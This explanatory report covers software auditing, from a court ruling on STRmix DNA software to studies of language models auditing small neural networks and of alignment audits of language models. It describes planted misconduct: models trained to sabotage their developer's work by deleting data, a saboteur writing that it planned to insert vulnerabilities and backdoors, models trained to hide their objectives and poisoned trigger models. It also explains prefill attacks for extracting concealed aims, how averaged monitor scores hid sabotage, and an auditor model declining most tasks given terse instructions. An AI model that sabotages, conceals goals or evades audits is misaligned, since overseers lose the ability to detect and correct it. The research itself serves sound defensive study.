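In March 2025 Lemieux ruled that STRmix was reliable and that a jury could hear the evidence. He did not require the program to meet IEEE 1012, the standard for independent checking, which he considered voluntary for DNA software. He relied heavily on tests with known samples. In an FBI test, STRmix's results supported including a non-contributor in 0.1% of comparisons and excluded a true contributor in 6.1%. The state police had also used traditional methods to analyse evidence from the case itself, DNA on a pair of jeans from Caneiro's home, and their findings were consistent with STRmix's.

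Lemieux described code review as a form of peer review and cited Martin's praise as support for the program. Martin's opinion is useful evidence of how well the programmers wrote the code, but he had warned that good developers write bugs all the time. Lemieux also accepted that passing a review does not prove a program reliable, but he overstated this when he wrote that a failure to find errors has, at best, "no bearing on their existence". That is true only if the reviewer had no chance of finding one.

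A jury convicted Caneiro on all counts in February 2026. Two months later, Judge Lemieux denied a motion for a new trial in which the defence accused him of hostility towards its lead lawyer (*State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, 2026). Caneiro received four consecutive life sentences, according to Crime + Investigation's *Paul Caneiro Found Guilty in Brutal Colts Neck Family Murders* (2026). Lemieux's ruling on STRmix is an unpublished trial court decision, so it does not bind other courts.

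### The chance of finding a fault that is there

How much a clean review should reassure anyone depends on how likely the reviewer was to find a fault if there was one. Let p be the probability, before the review, that the code contains a fault that matters, and d the probability that the review would find it. If the review finds nothing, the probability that the code contains such a fault falls from p to

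p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose that before the review there is a 50% probability that the code contains the fault. If the review had a 90% chance of finding the fault if it was there, a clean result lowers that probability to 9%. If the review had only a 5% chance, a clean result lowers it to 49%, and the court has learned almost nothing.

Nobody has measured d for the STRmix reviews, but we can estimate it roughly by multiplying the share of the relevant code that the reviewer read closely by the chance of noticing a fault there. In Basili and Selby's experiment, one person found about half of the faults in a short program. A reviewer who did as well, but read only a tenth of the relevant code closely, would have a 5% chance of finding any particular fault.

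Time limits how much code a reviewer can read. Finifter and Wagner cite a rate of 100 to 200 lines an hour for a meticulous inspection. At that rate, a reviewer could read 2,400 to 4,800 lines in three eight-hour days, which would be less than 3% of a program the size of TrueAllele. A reviewer can concentrate on the routines that calculate the ratio, but Adams spent some of his three days trying to make the program work.

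Running the program would have helped with some faults more than others. A reviewer who could follow a sample through STRmix might notice fault 8, in which the weights no longer added up to 1. Fault 9 was intermittent and depended partly on the speed of the computer, so it might not occur while the reviewer was watching. The reviewer's aim also matters, because someone assessing the general quality of the code may not check each formula.

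Several clean reviews are more reassuring than one only if they could have found different things. If five reviewers each independently had a 20% chance of finding a fault, the chance that all five would miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the same person does all five reviews under the same restrictions, that chance could remain close to 80%. Adams testified that people defended STRmix by saying that experts had reviewed its code four or five times, when he had done most of those reviews himself. He declined to review version 2.8.0 because he felt "complicit" in partial reviews that he could not discuss afterwards.

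The developers could measure d by giving an old version of STRmix to reviewers who had not seen their fault list, under the conditions they set for defence experts, and counting how many of the known faults the reviewers found. The three inspections before 2021 were a rough version of this experiment. The developers say that some of the listed faults were in the code at the time and that the reviewers detected none that affected performance. But all of these faults were found through calculation or use, so the results might underestimate how well reviewers would do with faults that are easier to see in the code.

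## Auditing small neural networks from their weights and from queries

Researchers can measure how likely an auditor is to find a fault in a small neural network, something nobody has measured for STRmix. They plant the defects themselves and check each of the auditor's findings by running the network on hundreds of thousands of inputs. If the auditor is a language model, they can also test it with different access to the same network. The model starts each session with no memory of the last, so researchers can give it the weights in one session and only queries in another, whereas a person who had read the weights would still remember them when testing the network from outside.

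The method is very new. In early November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could often tell what a small network did by reading its weights as text. Given 17,253 weights and no tools, it identified the video game that one network played. Within days, other researchers were testing whether language models could find defects planted in networks.

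### Reading 433 weights

Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, their four-rule radiotherapy protocol and the 433 weights of one network at a time. Claude could not run code, so it had to do all its arithmetic in text. They asked it to decide whether the network followed the protocol, describe the requests on which it did not, and propose changes to the weights. The instructions did not mention planted flaws.

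Of the 18 flawed networks, twelve had a confound that hid one of the four rules, three had the shifted spinal cord threshold, and three had the hidden trigger. Opus 5.5 got credit only if its description held up on test requests and covered at least half of the failures the flaw caused. It succeeded with 16 of the 18 networks (89%, 95% confidence interval 67% to 97%).

In separate sessions, Opus 5.5 received the protocol but no weights, and could send the network up to three batches of 50 requests. It also saw the score behind each decision, which is slightly more than pure black-box access gives.

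| Planted flaw | Found from the weights | Found with up to 150 queries | Found by a simple weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule hidden by a confound | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Threshold shifted by 3 gray | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Queries found every confound and shifted threshold that Nusrat and Nusrat tested them on, though that was only one network for each. Queries were also faster, taking two to three minutes per network, while reading the weights took 15 to 26 minutes for the networks with a hidden jaw rule. Each method found one of the three triggers, but in different networks, so an auditor who used both would have found two.

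Opus 5.5 might have guessed the flaws from the protocol, which has only four rules to break. To check this, Nusrat and Nusrat asked it three times to predict the flaw without weights or queries. Each time it picked the jaw rule, the most complicated of the four, and predicted that the network would send too many requests to a physicist, when it actually sent too few. With the weights, it named the right rule in all nine networks where a confound had hidden one of the other three. Guessing the same rule every time would have been right for at most three of those nine.

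### How a flaw shows in single units

Training strengthens a connection when doing so reduces the error. If a confound hides a rule about the jaw, so that the network can get every training example right without using the jaw inputs, its connections from those inputs tend to stay weak, which leaves a simple trace of the hidden rule in the weights.

An auditor can measure the overall strength of an input's connections directly from the weights. Each input has 16 weights, one for each unit in the first layer, and the strength is the square root of the sum of their squares. Nusrat and Nusrat calculated this for every input and picked the rule whose inputs had the weakest connections. This method identified the hidden rule in all 12 networks, and in eight others with a confound, without using a language model.

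A shifted threshold leaves a different trace. The spinal cord rule compares two doses: the lowest that the patient's anatomy allows (the floor) and the highest that the request permits (the limit). A request needs a physicist if the floor is above the limit. Before the network uses a dose, it subtracts 50 and divides by 10. Suppose that a unit gives the floor a weight of w and the limit a weight of −w, and then adds a constant b. Its total is

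w × (floor − 50)/10 − w × (limit − 50)/10 + b = w × (floor − limit)/10 + b.

The unit switches on when this total is positive. If w is positive, that happens when the floor exceeds the limit by more than −10b/w. For example, if w is 2 and b is −0.52, the unit switches on at a difference of 2.6 gray. In a network that follows the protocol, the unit should switch on at a difference of about zero.

The first such unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 gray in the three networks with a shifted threshold, and at 0.03 gray or less in every other network that had one. Opus 5.5's answers show that it found the shift by doing the same calculation.

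The simple statistics therefore matched the language model on both kinds of flaw, but Nusrat and Nusrat chose those statistics knowing what they had planted, while Opus 5.5 had to work out what kind of flaw to look for. The connection-strength statistic found none of the shifted thresholds, and neither statistic found a trigger.

A trigger is harder to see because it probably involves several units, each of which may look unremarkable on its own. For the trigger to activate only between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, a network has to detect both ends of that range and combine the result with the input for a missing structure.

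### The chance of hitting the trigger

The trigger is also a difficult target for queries. The volume to be treated ranges from 80 to 400 cubic centimetres, so the trigger's range of 4 covers 1.25% of it. In the random test requests, 20% named a missing structure. The trigger can therefore affect at most 0.25% of such requests, and by the formula for random testing, the chance that at least one of 150 hits it is

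1 − (1 − 0.0025)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 31%.

The true figure is lower, because some requests in the range break another rule and go to a physicist anyway. The actual failure rate is about one request in 1,000, so 150 random queries have a 14% chance of including at least one failure.

An auditor who chooses queries carefully can do much better. If every request names a missing structure and breaks no other rule, the chance rises to about 85%. If the auditor also spaces the volumes 4 cubic centimetres apart, about 80 requests will cover the whole range, and one of them must land in the trigger's range. But the auditor has to suspect the right rule and the right input. One network with a trigger also failed almost only when no part of the jaw lay inside the area to be treated, so a series of requests with some jaw inside it would probably have missed the trigger.

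Opus 5.5 found only one trigger with queries, and only partly succeeded. The range it reported was 4.5 times too wide, and it got credit only because Nusrat and Nusrat had added many test requests from inside the trigger's true range.

### Queries with a calculator

Asking an auditor to read weights without tools tests both whether seeing the weights helps and whether the auditor can do a great deal of arithmetic without a computer. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the two. They trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict whether simulated patients with bleeding around the brain would die within a month. Using simulated patients let them plant relationships in the data. In some networks, risk began to climb when a laboratory value passed 6, while in others it rose only when two laboratory values were both high.

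GPT-6 Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced each network's predictions. It succeeded if the formula included the planted relationship at no less than half its real strength. In each session it had either the weights and no tools, the weights and a calculator that could run code, or the same calculator with query access but no weights.

| Weights in the network | Weights, no calculator | Weights and calculator | Queries and calculator |
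|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2,817 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | Not tested |
| 3,457 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | Not tested |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without the calculator, Astra became unreliable once the network had 3,457 weights. In the sessions that failed, it wrote that it could not do the calculations it had planned, and it approximated the network around one typical patient instead. With the calculator, it found every planted relationship, whether or not it could see the weights. It also raised no false alarms in 21 sessions on networks with nothing planted.

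Queries can work this well because a calculator can send a network thousands of inputs at once. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether two laboratory values affect risk only in combination. Let f(a, b) be the network's output when the values are a and b and everything else stays fixed. The auditor can calculate

f(8, 8) − f(8, 2) − f(2, 8) + f(2, 2).

The result can be calculated without the weights. If the two effects are additive, it is zero. If risk rises only when both values are high, it is positive, and its size measures that increase.

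But the planted relationships affected a large share of patients, so almost any systematic set of queries would test them. Liu and Yang planted no narrow triggers, so their result shows that access to the weights adds little when looking for broad flaws in smooth networks, but leaves open whether it would help find rare flaws.

Liu and Yang also write that queries did worse than weight reading in the radiotherapy study. Nusrat and Nusrat's results do not support this, and the two studies agree more closely than Liu and Yang suggest. Queries found the confounds and the shifted threshold in every network where the researchers tried them, and both methods found one trigger in three.

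Liu and Yang then tested a flaw that an auditor might meet in practice. They imagined that families took some dying patients home and that the hospital never recorded the deaths. To simulate this, they lowered the recorded risk for women farmers over 65 and trained a network on those records. The odds of death it gave for this group were about a fifth of those from a network trained on correct records. With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six sessions, three with the weights and three with queries only. On the network trained on correct records, it raised a false alarm in one of six sessions, in which it had the weights.

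A short script that used only queries found the same group in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang already knew what form the flaw took when they wrote the script.

The wording of the instructions mattered more than access to the weights. With a one-sentence instruction and no calculator, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. Given a paragraph of instructions to make reasonable assumptions and continue, it declined none of 24. A study that counted those refusals as missed flaws would have badly underestimated what Astra could find.

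### A blinded audit with queries only

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used 32 models trained on real records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients, rather than on simulated patients, which produce tidier networks. Eight models were clean and 24 had one planted flaw each. Some flawed models underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that, for example, being drowsy on arrival lowered the predicted risk of death. The rest had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

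Astra audited each model three times, using only queries and a calculator, without knowing which models were flawed. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions. All three misses involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three sessions on each model always agreed, so the result is best read as 23 of the 24 flawed models found (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). A script written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

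The instructions to Astra also named the three kinds of problem, but did not say that anyone had planted one. The experiment therefore does not show how well queries would find an unexpected kind of flaw. It also does not compare queries with weights on the flawed models, because Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights only for two clean networks, where having the weights barely improved its description.

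Astra also reported 1,132 other problems. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the reports that failed described real features of the model that were smaller than the check required. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models.

### When a sound network looks flawed

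Opus 5.5 also had more trouble with healthy networks than with flawed ones when it read weights. Nusrat and Nusrat gave it five healthy networks, and it cleared two. Its allowance ran out before it had finished two others, and the researchers told it to answer anyway. It cleared one of these, calling the verdict tentative, and reported a nonexistent flaw in the other. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. Part of the trouble was that an automatic safety filter interrupted five of the eight sessions on healthy networks. But clearing a network is also harder than finding a flaw, because the auditor has to rule out every flaw instead of stopping at the first one.

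When most networks are sound, even a modest rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged networks are sound too. Suppose a hospital audits 1,000 networks, of which 100 are flawed. An auditor that detects 89% of flawed networks will flag 89 of them. If it raises a false alarm on one sound network in five, it will also flag 180 of the other 900. Only 89 of the 269 flagged networks, or about a third, are flawed.

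In general, if p is the share of networks that are flawed, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged networks that are really flawed is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The detection rate in this example comes from 18 networks and the false-alarm rate from only 5. One false alarm in five is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 62%. As the false-alarm rate rises across that range, the share of flagged networks that are really flawed falls from just over 70% to about 14%.

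The hospital could ignore verdicts that the auditor gave only because its allowance had run out. In this study, that would have removed the one false alarm and kept all 16 detections, but left three of the five healthy networks without a verdict. No false alarms in five networks would still be compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate as high as 45%.

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger test. The researchers trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of tiny networks, each with about 2,000 weights. Its training included networks with various harmless oddities but none with a hidden trigger. At one setting, the model flagged 94% of 50 networks with a trigger and 20% of 50 clean ones. A stricter setting would raise fewer false alarms but miss more triggers.

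The table applies the same formula to each auditor, assuming that one system in ten is flawed.

| Auditor and rule for flagging | Flaws detected | False alarms | Share of flagged systems that are really flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 reading weights, any reported flaw | 16 of 18 networks | 1 of 5 networks | 33% |
| Trained weight reader, at the setting above | 94% of 50 networks | 20% of 50 networks | 34% |
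| Astra with queries on stroke models, any reported problem | 69 of 72 sessions | 21 of 24 sessions | 11% |
| Astra with queries on stroke models, only if the first problem listed passes a program's check | At least 68 of 72 sessions | 6 of 24 sessions | About 30% |

Flagging every stroke model with a reported problem would be almost useless, since 10% of the models are flawed to begin with. In 68 of the 69 sessions where Astra found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first. Checking only the first item on the list, with a program that sends its own queries, therefore removes most false alarms while missing almost none of the planted flaws that Astra found.

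The stroke models also show that false alarms can be hard to define. No written protocol gives the correct risk for every patient, and some kinds of model predict in steps by design. Some problems Astra reported in "clean" models may have been worth fixing even though nobody had planted them.

An auditor who has found one flaw may have missed others. Nusrat and Nusrat's four practice networks had an accidental flaw as well as the planted one. The networks sent to automated planning about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Opus 5.5 found the planted flaw in all four networks but did not mention the accidental one.

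A program called a formal verifier can clear a network this small more reliably, but it requires the weights. Each unit is either off or on, and for any fixed pattern, the final score is a weighted sum of the inputs. The verifier can work through the possible patterns and either prove that the network follows the protocol on every request or produce a request on which it fails. Queries alone could not provide such a proof. Nusrat and Nusrat did not run a verifier, but they expect that one would do better than a language model on networks of this size. However, a verifier needs an exact protocol, and the work grows quickly with the number of units.

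### Larger networks

Language models are worse at reading the weights of larger networks. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image-recognition networks with about 125,000 parameters each and no tools. The model did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers but only sampled the middle layers, and it tended to fill in what the weights meant from its knowledge of well-known datasets.

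One network had been trained to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of vehicles and animals. Opus 5.5 correctly separated the network's ten outputs into vehicles and animals. After Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Opus 5.5 still found the two groups, but it labelled the individual outputs in the usual CIFAR-10 order and misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised photographs of animals. Most of these results come from single sessions.

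The radiotherapy auditor had less need to guess at meaning because its instructions named all eight inputs and stated the rules. An auditor who receives only a file of weights doesn't have the input names or the rules. Size is also an obstacle. Each weight takes about ten characters to print, so a network of 125,000 weights takes over a million characters.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, tried a much larger target, two language models with 190 million weights each. They had poisoned one of them to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. They told GPT-6 Astra that one model was poisoned and let it read the weight files but not run code.

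When the poison was part of training from the start, Astra picked the right model in all 10 sessions, which would happen by luck about once in 1,000 tries. It had found that a few rare tokens (the units of text a language model reads) had trained weights in the poisoned model but seemingly untrained weights in the clean one. Astra took these tokens to be the trigger, but Goworek and colleagues think they were probably left over from the gibberish. When the researchers added the poison in a short extra round of training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 sessions, which is not clearly better than guessing.

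Astra never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model did. It could tell from the weights that something was unusual about the model's training, which would justify a closer look, but the owner still wouldn't know what to guard against. Astra also knew that exactly one model was poisoned, so the test can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Comparing a suspect network with a clean one also helps other methods, as does a hint about what to look for. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which one team trained two similar image networks, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to identify the harmful one. The second team was always right when it used the first team's hints and searched for inputs that made the networks fail. Its other techniques, such as comparing the two networks or adding random noise, gave less consistent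 results.

### Repairing a network by editing its weights

In the small networks, the weights were most useful after a flaw had been detected, because they showed where it was and how to correct it. In the earlier example, a unit in the spinal cord calculation switched on 2.6 gray too late because its constant was −0.52. Changing the constant to 0 corrects this. Opus 5.5 repaired the shifted thresholds in the same way, changing only the constants of one to three units.

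A hidden jaw rule took more work because the network had no existing version of the rule to adjust. Opus 5.5 built it from units that were almost never active. In the practice networks, it used one unit for each of the rule's two conditions and a third that switched on only when both held.

Opus 5.5's edits removed the flaw in all 16 networks where it had found one, changing a median of 3 of the 433 weights and constants. Nusrat and Nusrat then ran each repaired network on about 420,000 requests. Fourteen of the repairs spoiled no previously correct decisions, and the other two spoiled 2 and 18. Opus 5.5 also edited two networks after reporting flaws that did not exist, and those edits spoiled 1,181 and 2,018 correct decisions.

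These repairs are some evidence that Opus 5.5 had understood the shifted thresholds, since changing a few constants corrected the decisions. They are weaker evidence that it had understood the hidden rules, because a newly built rule would work regardless of what the rest of the network did. Nusrat and Nusrat did not switch off the units that Opus 5.5 named to check whether they did what it described.

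Nusrat and Nusrat also tried the usual alternative, fine-tuning, by training each flawed network further on 200,000 requests with the correct decisions. This took about three seconds and repaired all 18 networks, including the three with triggers, and it typically made only three correct decisions wrong. But it changed 432 or 433 of the 433 numbers, which effectively produced a new network, whereas a physicist can check an edit to three numbers by hand. Fine-tuning also requires someone to supply the correct decisions, which was easy here only because the protocol was a written rule.

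Liu and Yang had less success with edits. They asked Astra to raise the network's output for women farmers over 65 by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else unchanged. Their networks respond smoothly to age, so an exact jump at 65 is impossible. Astra chose to minimize the largest error for any patient, and added 0.8 for everyone. No patient is then off by more than 0.8, which is the best possible result by that standard, but the difference between the groups stays the same. When Liu and Yang stated how much error they would accept and provided a calculator, Astra raised the group's output by about 1.5 and changed other patients' by 0.2 on average, which was slightly worse than a simple script's result.

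Some of Opus 5.5's successful repairs had a hidden fault. They used weights of 100,000 or more, but many computers run neural networks in a compact 16-bit format that cannot hold a number above 65,504. When Nusrat and Nusrat ran the repaired networks in that format, most of those with such large weights produced an undefined score for every request. An undefined score does not count as positive, so every request went to automated planning, including all those that needed a physicist. Testing the repair in the original format would not have revealed the fault, but running the same test requests in the format the hospital uses would have.

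## Finding planted behaviours in language models

A large language model has billions of weights, too many for a person to read. Auditors therefore either study what the model writes or use tools that help them interpret its internal activity. Researchers have compared the two approaches on models with planted behaviours.

### How a behavioural audit works

A behavioural audit needs only black-box access. The auditor thinks of a situation in which the model might misbehave, writes a message that creates it, and reads the reply. If the reply looks odd, the auditor repeats the request with one detail changed to find out what triggers the behaviour, then tests that theory on new requests.

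Asking the model about its aims is unreliable, because developers can train it to deny them. Auditors can get around this training with a prefill attack, in which they write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. They can also have the model write the user's next message, or give it a passage of plain text to complete outside any conversation. The training mostly covers replies that the model writes as an assistant, so it may not carry over to other kinds of text.

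Language models can do much of this work. Petri, an auditing program from Anthropic, starts from short instructions that describe what to test. One model turns each instruction into a long conversation with the model under audit, and another scores the conversation for signs of misconduct. People can then read the highest-scoring conversations. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an earlier agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

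In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the version of Petri that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

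Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging the scores obscured it. For example, if 20 of 2,000 conversations score 9 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.07. Bowman caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

The test was easier than a real audit might be, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Even so, Bowman missed some evidence. When researchers gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed" to complete, it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

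### Probes and sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of activations for every token. An auditor who wants to detect deception can train a probe on them. The auditor collects some replies that are honest and some that are deceptive, runs the model on each, and records the activations h₁, h₂ and so on at one layer. A standard fitting procedure then looks for weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a constant b, that make the score

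w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

positive for the deceptive replies and negative for the honest ones. The auditor checks the probe on labelled replies that played no part in the fitting. If it does well, the auditor can use it to score new conversations.

A probe takes little compute to run, but it detects only the property that distinguished its training examples, which may not be the intended one. If all the deceptive replies were long, the probe may have learned to detect length. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites a study in which simple probes detected models that misbehaved when a trigger appeared, but notes that nobody has established whether this would work on deceptive models trained to resist detection. The auditing experiments below did not use probes.

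A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so an auditor can use one without knowing what to look for. It is a separate network, which researchers train on activations from a large collection of text. It learns to rebuild each list of activations, h, as a sum of a few patterns:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c.

Each d is a fixed pattern, or feature, each a is the strength of that feature at the current token, and c is a constant list. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero at any one token. One of the experiments below uses a million features.

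The auditor works out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active. A feature that is most active on recipes and cake reviews probably has to do with baking. The auditor then gives the suspect model a prompt and examines the most active features. If one is surprising, the auditor can investigate it by questioning the model or searching its training data.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

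In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams different access to the same model. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network trained to score replies as people would. To create the model for the teams, the researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

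The model also began to exploit the other five, which this training had never rewarded. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective, to write whatever reward models supposedly score highly, and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective. A team succeeded if it traced the model's odd behaviour to the supposed errors and identified more than 90% of them.

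| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature related to reward-model errors | 1.5 hours, by one researcher |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Conversation, features and prefill attacks, then a feature related to reward-model errors | 11 hours; 31 researcher-hours |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefill attacks and keyword searches of the data | 6 hours; 10 researcher-hours |
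| 4 | Queries only | Did not find the objective | Over 14 hours; over 70 researcher-hours |

The researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors". After inspecting almost 200 of the most active features, they found one that was strongest on the invented documents.

Team 2 started by listing strange behaviours, such as a film recommendation added to an unrelated answer. It found a feature that was active when the model changed the subject in this way, and looked at similar features. One of these led the team to training examples with a label for a hidden scratchpad, which the researchers had forgotten to remove. The team used the label in prefill attacks and discovered more odd behaviours. When it put a list of these behaviours into a prompt, the eighth most active feature concerned reward-model errors.

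Team 3 had the weights but only queried the model. It collected hundreds of replies that began as private notes about what not to mention, and some referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for a fictional person's name found one of the invented documents. The name recurred only because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing it, so a search like this would probably not work in a real audit.

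Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. Marks and colleagues believe the team could have succeeded, since the model would describe the Oxford study in detail to anyone who asked about it, but the team had no reason to ask. Without the training data, the team also could not rule out that someone had trained the model to produce each odd behaviour directly.

### Separating the training data from the weights

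All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up only 1 in 10,000 of the texts they received. Team 3 did so without using the weights. The main difference between its access and Team 4's was therefore the training data, which is outside-the-box access. The teams also differed in size and background, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic, so this comparison is suggestive at best. No team had the weights without the data, so the game cannot show what the weights alone would have contributed.

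Marks and colleagues later found that Team 1 could also have succeeded without the sparse autoencoder. They used the team's sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search used a small, unrelated model and required no access to the suspect one. The autoencoder may therefore have served as an elaborate way to search the training data.

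The feature was active when the model processed a recipe with inappropriate chocolate, whereas a semantic search with such examples usually failed. The feature was also active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 96 of 100 ordinary conversations. This suggests that an auditor could find information about the objective in the weights without a well-chosen query. However, the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these comparisons.

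*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which language models audited a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same hidden objective. The auditors had access to the model's internals but not to the data. The paper's new tool consists of two networks that start as copies of the audited model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

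According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors using this tool without access to the training data uncovered the model's planted objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the tool described this as a known reward-model error. Internal access therefore helped auditors who had no training data, although at least 85% of their attempts still failed.

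Sparse autoencoders did not help in this experiment. The researchers had trained them only on general text, and the autoencoders yielded features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea of a reward-model error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that auditors in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. An outside auditor who receives the weights but not the training data may therefore get much less from this method than Team 1 did.

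When auditors could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they did well and the new tool added nothing. With the complete training data, they did worse because they tended to search the later stages of training, where they expected the problem to be, and the tool did help. More access can evidently make an audit harder if the auditor looks in the wrong place.

The descriptions also need checking. In one case the tool wrongly described a text as containing the words "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur in several descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. The choice of layer also matters, because descriptions from a version trained on a later layer included individual habits but not reward models.

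### A model that stopped confessing

Some of the black-box clues in the original game came from the model revealing information it was meant to conceal. When Marks and colleagues gave it plain text about the assistant's strange behaviour to complete, 11.4% of the completions contained important information about the supposed errors, compared with 1.2% of conversations when they had it write the user's messages.

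Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained it more successfully not to confess. Both techniques failed almost completely on this model, and prefill attacks also produced almost no confessions, even when the attacking model had been given the secret objective. Team 3's method of gathering clues would probably not have worked either, though a search of the training data still could have.

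The researchers then examined the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They used a sparse autoencoder that someone else had trained on the original Llama model, without the invented documents. One feature was active when the model recommended a film, added unnecessary decimal places or exploited other supposed errors, and also when it read the documents describing those errors. But in the original Llama model, this feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who did not know the secret might have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game, so they could not say whether the feature would have helped a team.

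### AuditBench

The games with human teams are too small to compare many tools, and a person who has learned the answer cannot play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the single target with 56 models. Each target had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

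Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess its behaviour. The milder method trained the model to imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stricter one also penalised replies that confessed it. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

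The auditor could always chat with its target and set the target's instructions. In 12 of the 13 tool configurations, it also had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated every audit 16 times.

| Tools | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat and text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
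| Chat and writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefill attacks, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and any one of those three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and a set of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them on the target and returned all the results at once. The same techniques were no better than ordinary chat when the auditor had to write every prompt itself.

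The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, activation oracles and the logit lens. Steering changes the activations while the model runs. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next word. The table compares the tools' average success with that of chat alone.

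| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From example conversations | Milder | Changed by less than 1 percentage point |
| From documents | Stricter | Down by 3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Stricter | Down by 3.8 points |

Even in the group where they helped most, white-box tools added only about one success per 15 audits. On the same models, text completion with generated prompts succeeded 86.6% of the time. The white-box gains are averages across tools that differed widely. Activation oracles and one of the steering methods did best, while the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little in any group.

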